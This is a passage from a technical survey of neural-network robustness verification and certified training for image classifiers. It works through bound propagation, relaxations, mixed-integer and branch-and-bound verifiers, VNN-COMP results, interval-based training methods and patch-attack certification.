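It would be natural to hope for something cleverer than two lines per neuron that got below 3. A linear program can use all the lines together: for each neuron it allows any output that is at least 0, at least z and at most z/2 + 1. These conditions cut out a triangle, and no smaller convex shape contains the ReLU's graph over this range. (A convex shape is one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and convexity is what makes the optimisation easy.)

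The linear program still returns 3, which it reaches at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Both neurons receive an input of 1 there, so each outputs 1 in the real network, but the triangle also allows 1.5 each. Any method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex shape must also allow this point if it starts from the same ranges, so no such method can prove that the example is robust.

The limit also matters for real networks. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such relaxations exactly for classifiers of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between what faster relaxed verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Perfect per-neuron bounds were therefore not enough, and later work has mostly related neurons to each other or split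 them into cases.

A semidefinite relaxation relates them through products. The output h of a ReLU with input z satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and only max(0, z) satisfies all three. If d stands for the difference between the two neurons' outputs, adding up their product conditions and rearranging gives

(y − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

The right-hand side is at most 2, so y exceeds x₁ by at most √2, and y ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is below 2.5, which proves the example robust without any splitting. The relaxation treats every product of two variables as a new unknown and collects these unknowns in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every matrix of actual products satisfies. This condition is enough for the argument above to hold, and the relaxation gives exactly the bound 1 + √2.

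Semidefinite relaxations are hard to scale because their matrix has a row and a column for every neuron. For the traffic-sign network's 33,664 ReLUs, it would have more than a billion entries. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of these relaxations at around 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation reaches millions. They add that the method depends on good ranges for the inner neurons but requires too much computation to find those ranges itself. They combine semidefinite conditions with bound propagation for attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, where separate ranges are an especially poor fit. For l-infinity attacks, they consider bound propagation alone highly effective. Semidefinite relaxations do not appear among the listed methods of any of the five highest-placed tools in the 2026 contest.

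### Turning the network into a mixed-integer program

An exact method has to represent the fact that a ReLU is either on or off and never partly on. Mixed-integer programming does this with a switch a for each unstable neuron, which may only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The third condition forces the output to 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force it to equal z when a = 1. The rest of the network is already linear, so a general-purpose solver can search the whole problem for the highest y.

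Such a solver begins by letting the switches take fractional values. In the example, this brings back the triangle and the bound of 3, with both switches at 3/4. The solver then tries the switches at 0 and 1 and solves the resulting problems until no fraction remains, which brings the answer down to exactly 2. In the worst case it has to go through every combination, as with any exact method. In practice, the number it tries depends a lot on l and u. If the ranges are narrow, the fractional problem is close to the real one, and a neuron whose range stays on one side of zero needs no switch at all. It is therefore worth computing narrow ranges before calling the solver.

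In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used a solver to determine whether an MNIST classifier was robust at ε = 0.1 on every test image. They found attacks for 4.38% of the images and proved the classifier robust on the rest. This was the first exact figure for such a classifier. A year earlier, ReluVal had proved fewer than half of its test digits robust, against smaller changes. The comparison somewhat overstates the solver's advantage, because Tjeng and colleagues' classifier had been trained in a way that made it easier to verify.

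General-purpose solvers run mainly on CPUs and slow down badly as the number of switches grows. α,β-CROWN still uses one for smaller networks, after computing the ranges with α-CROWN, but does the splitting itself for larger networks.

### Splitting neurons

Branch and bound applies the linear bounds to one case at a time. Suppose the program splits the sum neuron in the example. If that neuron is off, its output is 0 and only the difference neuron needs a line, so y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This case is below 2.5, and the program can close it. If the neuron is on, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂, and

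y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

The overall bound is the worse of the two, so after one split it is still 3, but half of the cases are gone. The program then splits the difference neuron in the remaining case. This gives y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 when both neurons are on, and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 when only the sum neuron is on. Every case is now closed, and the bound has reached the true maximum of 2 after the program closed three cases instead of a possible four. A hard image might have thousands of unstable neurons, and whether verifying it is feasible depends on how early the program can close most branches.

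The change from splitting pixels to splitting neurons came early. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes Neurify, the same group's successor to ReluVal. Neurify split the neurons that contributed most to the error, and it used linear bounds for unstable neurons where ReluVal had fallen back on plain intervals. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools.

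**Using the split in the bound.** Splitting a neuron makes it linear and also constrains the image. If the sum neuron is off, for example, x₁ + x₂ cannot be positive. Plain bound propagation cannot use this constraint, because its last step moves each pixel to an end of its range independently of the others. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, splitting may then barely tighten the bound. A linear-programming solver could include the constraint directly, but it is slow.

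β-CROWN gets around this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of moving a condition into the quantity being optimised. A small change to the example shows why it helps. Suppose the rival's score is y + x₂. With the sum neuron off, the linear bound becomes

(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,

which can reach 2 if the inputs are free to move anywhere in the box. Now add the term −β(x₁ + x₂), where β is zero or positive. On every image that this case allows, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, so the added term cannot make the expression smaller, and an upper bound on the new expression is also an upper bound on the old one. With β = 1/2 the two parts cancel and leave 1, which is the true maximum for this case.

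In a deep network the condition applies to a hidden neuron, and the backward pass adds the condition's term at that neuron's layer. The program adjusts the β values and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Any permitted values give a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the optimisation stops early. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver.

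Much of this speed comes from the graphics processor (GPU). Bounding each case takes the same matrix multiplications with slightly different numbers, so a GPU can process a large batch of cases in one pass. The eight highest-placed tools in the 2026 contest all ran on the machine with a GPU, which had 24 GB of graphics memory. Memory then limits the batch size, because each case needs its own slopes, multipliers and ranges.

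The choice of which neuron to split matters because splitting one that hardly affects the margin leaves two problems about as hard as the original. Ten such choices near the top of the tree would mean doing the same work up to 1,024 times. BaBSR quickly scores every unstable neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching, the usual choice in α,β-CROWN, tries splitting each of the top-scoring neurons and recomputes the bounds before choosing one.

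Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, go further and try out two levels of splits, though only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice does the most harm. For the verifier Marabou, they count how many other neurons become stable in each of a candidate's two cases, a and b, and score the candidate as ab/(a + b + 1), which favours an even result. A split that stabilises five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8 and would leave the second case nearly as hard as before.

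A trial split can also show that another neuron never needs splitting, because a neuron that is on in both cases is on everywhere. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, because the argument requires bounds that only improve after a split. CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line can switch when a range narrows, which may loosen a bound. Lookahead made both verifiers faster and let them solve up to 57% more problems.

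### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear condition that every actual solution meets but some relaxed ones do not. The fractional solution in the example sets both switches to 3/4, for a total of 1.5, but the number of neurons that are on must be a whole number. If at most one neuron is on, then y is at most 2, because each neuron's output is at most 2. If both are on, then y = 2x₁, which is also at most 2. Adding the condition y ≤ 2 to the relaxation therefore lowers the bound from 3 to 2 without branching.

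No one can find such a condition by hand in a real network. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which takes conditions (cuts) generated by a mixed-integer solver and gives each a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits. The solver runs on the CPU while the bounding stays on the GPU. On one contest benchmark of CIFAR-10 networks, GCP-CROWN proved twice as many cases as the best tool in the 2021 contest.

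BICCOS, from 2024, gets its cuts from the search itself. In the example, the program has shown that no attack exists with the sum neuron off. By symmetry, it could show the same for the difference neuron. Any attack must therefore have both switches at 1, and this holds everywhere in the tree, so only one case remains to be checked. More usually a closed case involves several splits. If the program has closed the case with neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off, no attack can have that combination, which it can write as

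a₃ + (1 − a₈) ≤ 1.

Other branches can then use this condition without repeating the proof. A cut that involves fewer neurons rules out more of the search space, so BICCOS also tries to drop splits the proof did not need.

A more recent addition to α,β-CROWN works on the images. The linear bound in the example was y ≤ x₁ + 2, which can only reach 2.5 where x₁ is at least 0.5. An attack with a smaller x₁ is therefore impossible, and the program can cut that part of the box away. With x₁ between 0.5 and 1, both neurons' inputs run from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

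y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which proves the example robust, again without splitting anything. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, use linear conditions in this way to shrink the region that a verifier still has to search and to narrow the ranges of inner neurons. The α,β-CROWN team reported that clipping cut the running time by more than half on one set of problems from control engineering, which have few inputs. In an image with thousands of pixels, a single linear condition typically removes only a little of each pixel's range, so the narrowing of inner ranges probably matters more there.

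### Results on image benchmarks

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for each benchmark separately. The table lists the results for α,β-CROWN on the image benchmarks with l-infinity perturbations. α,β-CROWN solved the most cases on each of them, excluding a rival's CIFAR-100 results, some of which were wrong.

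| Images | Network | Time per case | Cases | Proofs | Attacks | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10 | Fully connected, 0.6–1.1 million weights | about 30 s | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformers, about 70,000 weights | 100 s | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets, 2.5–3.8 million weights | 100 s | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet, 3.6 million weights | 100 s | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
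| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Binarised, 0.9–1.8 million weights | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, 138 million weights | about 20 min | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of weights is again a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The verifier settled every case on VGG-16, the largest network, but left more than a third undecided on the smallest networks, which are transformers. This is partly because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 values, so the 17 proofs do not show that the verifier can handle ImageNet classifiers against l-infinity attacks in general.

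The proof rates are not certified accuracies, because the benchmark organisers made the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems harder by removing images that plain CROWN could already prove robust. For the transformers, they also removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, which explains the zero in the attack column.

The traffic-sign result shows a weakness in the networks themselves. These classifiers restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy, and label up to 96% of ordinary test signs correctly. Yet α,β-CROWN found attacks in all but two of the 45 cases, and no better proof method could prove robustness where an attack exists. Nine of the cases allowed a change of only one grey level out of 255, and α,β-CROWN must have found attacks in at least seven of those.

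A tool called ReLUSplitter generates another benchmark, which isolates the effect of unstable neurons. The tool replaces some of a network's stable neurons with combinations of unstable ones without changing the function the network computes, so an image that was robust is still robust. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 such problems, and the next best tool solved 77. The original networks came from earlier contests and included fully connected ones for MNIST. The rewritten problems had three times the usual time limit.

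In 2026 α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques above: bound propagation with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based search over splits.

The most informative numbers for image classifiers come from a benchmark by Konstantin Kaulen that was new that year. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with methods that make them easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Only 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%) ran out of time, but those alone took about 35 days of computing.

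The undecided cases were spread very unevenly. A CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 had 83.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.0% certified accuracy, with 6.6% of cases timing out. A wider version of the same network had a higher ordinary accuracy of 85.4% but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, with 14.3% timing out. The verifier doesn't need to search images that a network mislabels, so the undecided images are presumably ones that the network labels correctly, and any of them might be robust. If so, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which network is more robust.

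At ε = 8/255, only about 1.3% of cases timed out on either version. A larger ball normally makes more neurons unstable, and Chiu and colleagues note that branch and bound and cutting planes typically become less effective as the radius grows. But these networks had been trained for the larger radius, which greatly lowered their accuracy. They labelled only about 57% of unaltered images correctly, and their certified accuracy was about 35%.

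### Many images and large networks

To measure certified accuracy, a verifier must check every test image, and most verifiers start from scratch on each one. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, try to verify several images together. Their program, BaVerLy, is complete and extends the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues.

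BaVerLy analyses each ball separately up to some middle layer and joins the sets only there, because digits of the same class tend to become more alike from layer to layer. Drawing one big box around several images at the input does not work. Even the two most similar digits in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in some pixel, so at ε = 0.1 a box around both balls would be at least 0.53 wide in that pixel and would contain a huge number of images that belong to neither ball. BaVerLy chooses which images to group by comparing which neurons each original image activates.

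If the solver proves the joined set safe, every image in the batch is robust. If it does not, its output identifies one ball that may contain an attack. BaVerLy removes that ball, verifies it separately, and continues with the rest, reusing earlier computations. The best batch size varies, since large batches save more work but fail more often. BaVerLy therefore tries different sizes during the run and increasingly favours those that have saved the most time.

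On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the images one by one, and up to 4.1 times. The average analysis time fell from 13 hours to 5. Much of the gain came from learning the batch size, which made the program 2.5 times as fast as it was without that step. Because the method is complete, it does not leave hard images undecided to gain speed. But batching does not change how the running time grows, so if one image has so many unstable neurons that the solver cannot finish, putting it in a batch with others will not help.

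Verifiers can also run out of memory on large networks, as α,β-CROWN did on the VGG network for redesigned traffic signs. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) cut a network into consecutive parts and verify them in turn. The verifier proves that the output of one part always stays within a certain set, then assumes that the input to the next part lies in that set. It repeats this until it reaches the scores, so it never has to hold the whole network's analysis in memory at once.

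The difficulty is choosing what to pass from one part to the next. Cutting the two-neuron example just before the ReLUs and passing on only the range of each neuron's input would again force the second part to allow both inputs to be 2 at once, so it could prove no bound tighter than y ≤ 4. Passing on the diamond of possible pairs would give the exact bound, y ≤ 2. The program, called CoVeNN, starts with simple assumptions and refines them when a later part of the proof fails. In a test with 7 networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many properties as existing verifiers. Cutting is less useful for networks that already fit in memory, since it can only discard information about how the parts are connected.

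## Training a network that can be verified

How much a verifier can prove about a network depends heavily on how the network was trained. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods, including adversarial training, under equal conditions. Adversarial training attacks each training image with PGD and trains the network on the result. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the adversarially trained network classified 99.47% of unaltered test digits correctly and 98.97% under attack, so it is probably robust on most of them. Yet the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB could not prove robustness for any of the first ten digits in 1,000 seconds each, so *CTBENCH* recorded a certified accuracy of roughly zero.

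Ten images is a small sample, but a larger test gave similar results. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a verifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images for up to 600 seconds each. It certified 1.2% of them at ε = 2/255 and none at 8/255, for networks with 73% and 42% accuracy under attack. (On TinyImageNet at 1/255 it certified 17.4%, so adversarial training does not always rule out proofs.)

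A network trained only for accuracy is usually not very robust, so there is little robustness to prove. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), PGD attacks raised such a network's error on MNIST from 0.65% to 27.72% at ε = 0.1, and to 99.57% at ε = 0.2.

### A loss computed on guaranteed margins

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is a number that grows as the correct class does worse against its rivals. The usual choice, cross-entropy, can be written in terms of the margins:

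loss = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

Ordinary training uses the margins at the original image, and adversarial training uses the margins at the image the attack found. Certified training uses lower bounds on the margins that hold for every image in the ball.

The two-neuron example from the previous section shows why this matters. The correct class always scores 2.5, both inputs run from −1 to 1, and the rival scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose a second network is identical except that its rival scores 2·ReLU(x₁). Neither rival can score above 2, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for the first and 2 for the second, so it verifies only the second network.

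| Margin used in the loss | Two-neuron rival | One-neuron rival |
|---|---|---|
| At the original image, (0, 0) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| At the worst image in the box | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Guaranteed by interval arithmetic | 1.70 | 0.47 |

Ordinary and adversarial training have no reason to prefer either network here. Certified training prefers the one that is easier to verify.

The simplest form of certified training is interval bound propagation (IBP). For each training image, the program passes the ball around the image through the network as intervals, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each class's score. It computes the loss from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others, then updates the weights by gradient descent, as in ordinary training. If the intervals entering a layer have half-widths r, the intervals after the layer's weighted sums have half-widths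 |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Training can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking weights that widen the intervals without helping much with classification.

Gowal and colleagues made this method competitive. They combined the ordinary and certified losses,

L = κ · L(original image) + (1 − κ) · L(guaranteed margins),

and bounded each margin directly instead of bounding the two scores separately. An epoch, meaning one pass through the training images, took 3.5 seconds on a small MNIST network, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training. An earlier method based on linear relaxations took two minutes.

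Interval arithmetic gives very loose bounds on most networks, but training made them much tighter here. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, intervals alone showed that Gowal and colleagues' network had a worst-case error of at most 8.21%, and a mixed-integer solver lowered this bound only to 8.05%.

CROWN-IBP uses more precise bounds for the margin. It computes the ranges of the hidden neurons with intervals, then makes a CROWN-style backward pass from the output. Full CROWN is slower because it also makes a separate backward pass for every hidden neuron. The original version of CROWN-IBP gradually switches from the CROWN-IBP bounds to plain intervals during training.

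### Mixing attacks with bounds

The true worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss, which is too low when the attack misses the worst image, and the interval loss, which is too high when the bounds are loose. Loose bounds make interval-trained networks less accurate, because the weights have to satisfy stricter bounds than robustness requires. Several newer methods aim for a value between the two losses.

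**SABR** first runs an attack, then propagates intervals only for a small box around the image the attack found, keeping that box inside the original ball. If the box has a fifth of the full radius, each pixel's range at ε = 0.1 is 0.04 wide instead of 0.2.

**TAPS** splits the network into two parts. It propagates intervals through the first part, then searches for an attack on the second part within the box of values that the intervals allow. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole ball.

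**MTL-IBP** adds the two losses with a weight α:

L = (1 − α) · L(attacked image) + α · L(guaranteed margins)

With α = 0.1, the two-neuron network above has a loss of 0.60, and the one-neuron network's loss is still 0.47. Training is therefore still biased toward the easier network, but much less strongly.

None of these mixed losses is a sound bound, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. This does not affect the soundness of the final certificates, because a verifier checks the finished network separately, but verification takes more work. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists results for an MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Linear bounds alone certified 51.35% of the test images, and complete verification raised this to 63.24%.

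Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities for the original image even when the student receives an attacked one. It adds the interval loss to this objective. De Palma's CC-Dist instead trains the student to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer. The teachers are almost impossible to certify, but the students inherit some of the teachers' accuracy and become verifiable through the interval loss.

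The interval loss can have a very small weight, α. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering α steadily improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the interval loss became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Training with tighter bounds can lower certified robustness, even though such bounds penalise a network less for errors that no allowed perturbation can cause. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with different bounds and measured certified robustness at ε = 0.3. It was 86.8% with intervals, 75.4% with CROWN-IBP's bounds (omitting the later switch to intervals), and 70.2% with full CROWN, the tightest of the three.

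They also proved that if training always found the best possible weights, a strictly tighter method would certify at least as many images as a looser one, because it could use the looser method's best weights and certify at least as many images with them. The cause must therefore be that gradient descent finds worse weights when the bounds are tighter. Jovanović and colleagues argue that this is likely because the loss can jump suddenly and can be very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

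The jumps in CROWN's bound come from its rule for choosing the lower line of a ReLU. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a one-neuron network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x runs from −1 to 1 and w is the weight to be learned. If w is slightly above zero, the lower line has slope 1 and the lower bound on the output is w, which is close to 0. If w is zero or less, the line has slope 0 and the bound is 1. Gradient descent that minimizes the bound will lower w towards zero, and one step too far makes the bound jump from almost 0 to 1. The gradient does not reflect this jump. The interval bound has no such jump and is exact in this example.

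To test the explanation, Balauca and colleagues smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. With ordinary gradients, interval training reached 91.23% certified accuracy and DeepPoly, which computes the same bounds as CROWN, reached 90.04%. With the better of their two smoothing methods, DeepPoly rose to 91.88% and interval training fell to 90.46%. DeepPoly's tighter bounds now did better, which is good evidence that optimisation was the problem, though the gain over ordinary interval training was only 0.65 percentage points.

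Mao and colleagues used a linear approximation of each network to measure how close its interval bounds were to the best possible ones. At small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, which suggests that plain interval training restricts the weights too much. At large ε there was no such clear pattern, and loosening the bounds by relaxing the restrictions could lower certified accuracy.

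The theory does not settle how far this drawback can be avoided. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a proof that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function, but also cites work showing fundamental limits on interval-certified robustness.

### Starting gently

Interval training tends to fail if it starts at the full ε. A layer whose neurons each have 784 weights of size 1/28 widens every range 28-fold, and the ReLUs might then cut off half of each range. After three such layers, a range 0.2 wide grows to about 550. The loss then depends almost entirely on the width of the ranges, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights until the network hardly responds to the image.

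Training therefore often begins with a few epochs on the ordinary loss (warm-up), then raises ε from zero to its final value (ramp-up). A common schedule raises ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. Gowal and colleagues found that ε had to increase gradually, and they also lowered κ from 1 to 1/2 to increase the weight of the certified loss slowly. Later researchers dropped the κ schedule, but Kaulen and colleagues found that dropping it had made IBP and CROWN-IBP look worse than they are.

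The early versions needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up by choosing initial weights that keep the ranges from exploding and adding a penalty that controls range growth and the balance between active and inactive neurons. They also placed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, before each ReLU. Most later work uses all three techniques.

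Another kind of penalty targets unstable neurons, which are ReLUs whose computed ranges include both signs. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues used such a penalty to reduce the number of switches a mixed-integer solver had to branch on. The penalty does not measure robustness, so it has to be combined with a loss that does, such as adversarial loss. According to Gowal and colleagues, the resulting MNIST network had a verified error of 4.40% at ε = 0.1, while their own interval-trained network had 2.23%.

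Certified training reduces instability even without a dedicated penalty. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by running each MNIST network on 50 noisy copies of an image. Adversarially trained networks had far fewer unstable neurons than ordinarily trained ones. At ε = 0.1, IBP-trained networks had a third as many as networks trained with an advanced form of adversarial training. Many programs also penalise the sum of the absolute weights (L1 regularisation). Mao and colleagues use this mainly against overfitting, but it also narrows the intervals by shrinking the absolute weights.

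### Signs of failure

A large drop in accuracy is the easiest failure to notice. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust and trivial to verify, but its certified accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10%. Training with too much weight on the bounds makes a network behave more like this. Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 48.51% accuracy on unaltered images after IBP training at 8/255, compared with 91.27% after ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on small ImageNet images that had 15.96% accuracy, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training, and its certified accuracy was only 6.13%.

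Dead neurons are a less visible problem. A neuron that is off throughout the ball outputs zero and adds nothing to the width of later ranges, so interval training favors switching neurons off. If a neuron is off for every training image, it receives no gradient and is hard to revive. However, the share of active neurons is only a rough warning sign. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and still had better clean and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP, apparently because the task required them. On CIFAR-10, no certified method did this at the larger ε.

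A network may also be certifiable only up to the ε used in training. A proof at ε = 0.1 holds for every smaller ε, but not necessarily for 0.11. Training at a larger radius than the test radius provides some margin, and Gowal and colleagues' best MNIST network for ε = 0.1 was trained at 0.2. Kaulen and colleagues also found that a larger training radius often raised certified accuracy but usually lowered clean accuracy.

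The guarantee also does not extend to other kinds of change. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 types of corruption, and networks from both certified and adversarial training did badly on brightness changes that went beyond the l-infinity ball. Patch attacks require separate training, which can also use interval bounds.

### The best accuracies so far

Researchers usually compare these methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The AD-CERT results come from Melis and colleagues, who used α,β-CROWN. All others come from Mao and colleagues, who used MN-BaB.

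| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 99.47 / ≈0 | 99.43 / ≈0 | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 |
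| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |

On MNIST, certified training now reduces clean accuracy very little. At ε = 0.1, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is a quarter of a point below the 99.50% of ordinary training, and it certifies 27 more of the 10,000 test digits than IBP does. The remaining failures are mostly on the same digits for every method. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks at ε = 0.1 and found 93 test digits on which all six failed. If the failures were independent, there would have been almost no such digits.

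At ε = 0.3, careful tuning removes even the small advantage of the newer methods. When Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for good training settings, plain IBP reached 98.52% clean accuracy and 94.00% certified accuracy, the latter slightly above AD-CERT's. They suspect that interval-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark.

The newer methods show clear gains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they improve on IBP by about nine points in certified accuracy and more than eleven in clean accuracy. Tuning matters here too, and Kaulen and colleagues used it to raise CROWN-IBP to 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy. The competition network described in the previous section has 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy, which is higher on both measures than any certified training method in the table.

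At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly moved. A better verifier would not change this, because attacks already succeed on nearly all the images that remain uncertified. MTL-IBP's accuracy under attack was 36.02%, so a better verifier could have raised its certified accuracy by at most 0.61 points. SortNet, which uses other operations instead of ReLUs, reached a certified accuracy of 40.39%, which suggests that the architecture is part of what limits certified accuracy.

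Small differences in the table mean little, because Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to half a point when they repeated training with different random seeds. They also note that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When the team tuned on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high.

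### Traffic signs

Very little published work applies certified l-infinity training to GTSRB, and the common benchmarks do not include it. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports one small experiment on a network whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed values. The network had to distinguish only two signs, "construction ahead" and the 50 km/h limit. With robust training and ε = 2/255, it labelled 72% of the test images correctly, where always choosing the more common sign would give at least 50%. Without robust training it reached 98%, but certification failed for every image tested.

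Results on CIFAR-10 are a weak basis for predicting results on GTSRB, even though images in the two datasets have the same number of inputs at the usual 32 by 32 resolution. Traffic signs should be easier to classify than photographs of animals and vehicles because they have standard shapes and colours, but the 43 GTSRB classes include speed limits that differ in a single digit. None of the training studies described here reports certified accuracy for the full set of 43 classes.

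## Covering every patch position

The verifiers described so far can handle a patch at a known position, because its attack set is a box, like an l-infinity ball. The direct way to cover an unknown position is to run the verifier once for each position the patch could take. If every run returns a proof, the classifier is robust on that image. A single attack shows that it is not, so the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one.

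The running time is proportional to the number of positions. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) used fast bound propagation to check all 729 positions of a 2 by 2 patch on MNIST digits. This took 2.14 seconds per digit, or about 3 milliseconds per position, on a network with seven layers of 200 neurons. Branch and bound can take far longer. A 6 by 6 patch on a traffic sign also has 729 positions, and if each query used the full 480 seconds allowed in the competition, a single image would take about four days.

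Allowing more patches multiplies the number of position combinations to check. Two 2 by 2 patches on a digit image have 265,356 possible pairs of positions, which would take 13 minutes at 3 milliseconds each. Three patches have roughly 64 million combinations, which would take more than two days at the same rate.

A proof for all positions is also harder to get than a proof for one. Fischer and colleagues' MNIST network passed 97.0% of the single-position queries, but it passed all 729 on only 81.0% of the images. A minority of images must account for most failures, because almost no image would have passed all 729 queries if the failures had been spread evenly. Testing one random position per image would have suggested 97% instead of the correct 81%. A similar CIFAR-10 network passed 42.2% of the single-position queries, and passed at every position on 29.0% of the images.

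### Interval bounds at every position

Chiang and colleagues introduced the first certified defence against patches in 2020, and it uses this direct method with interval arithmetic. For each position p, the program passes the patch's box through the network and gets a guaranteed margin over each rival class j. It then keeps the smallest margin for each rival:

mⱼ = minₚ mⱼ(p)

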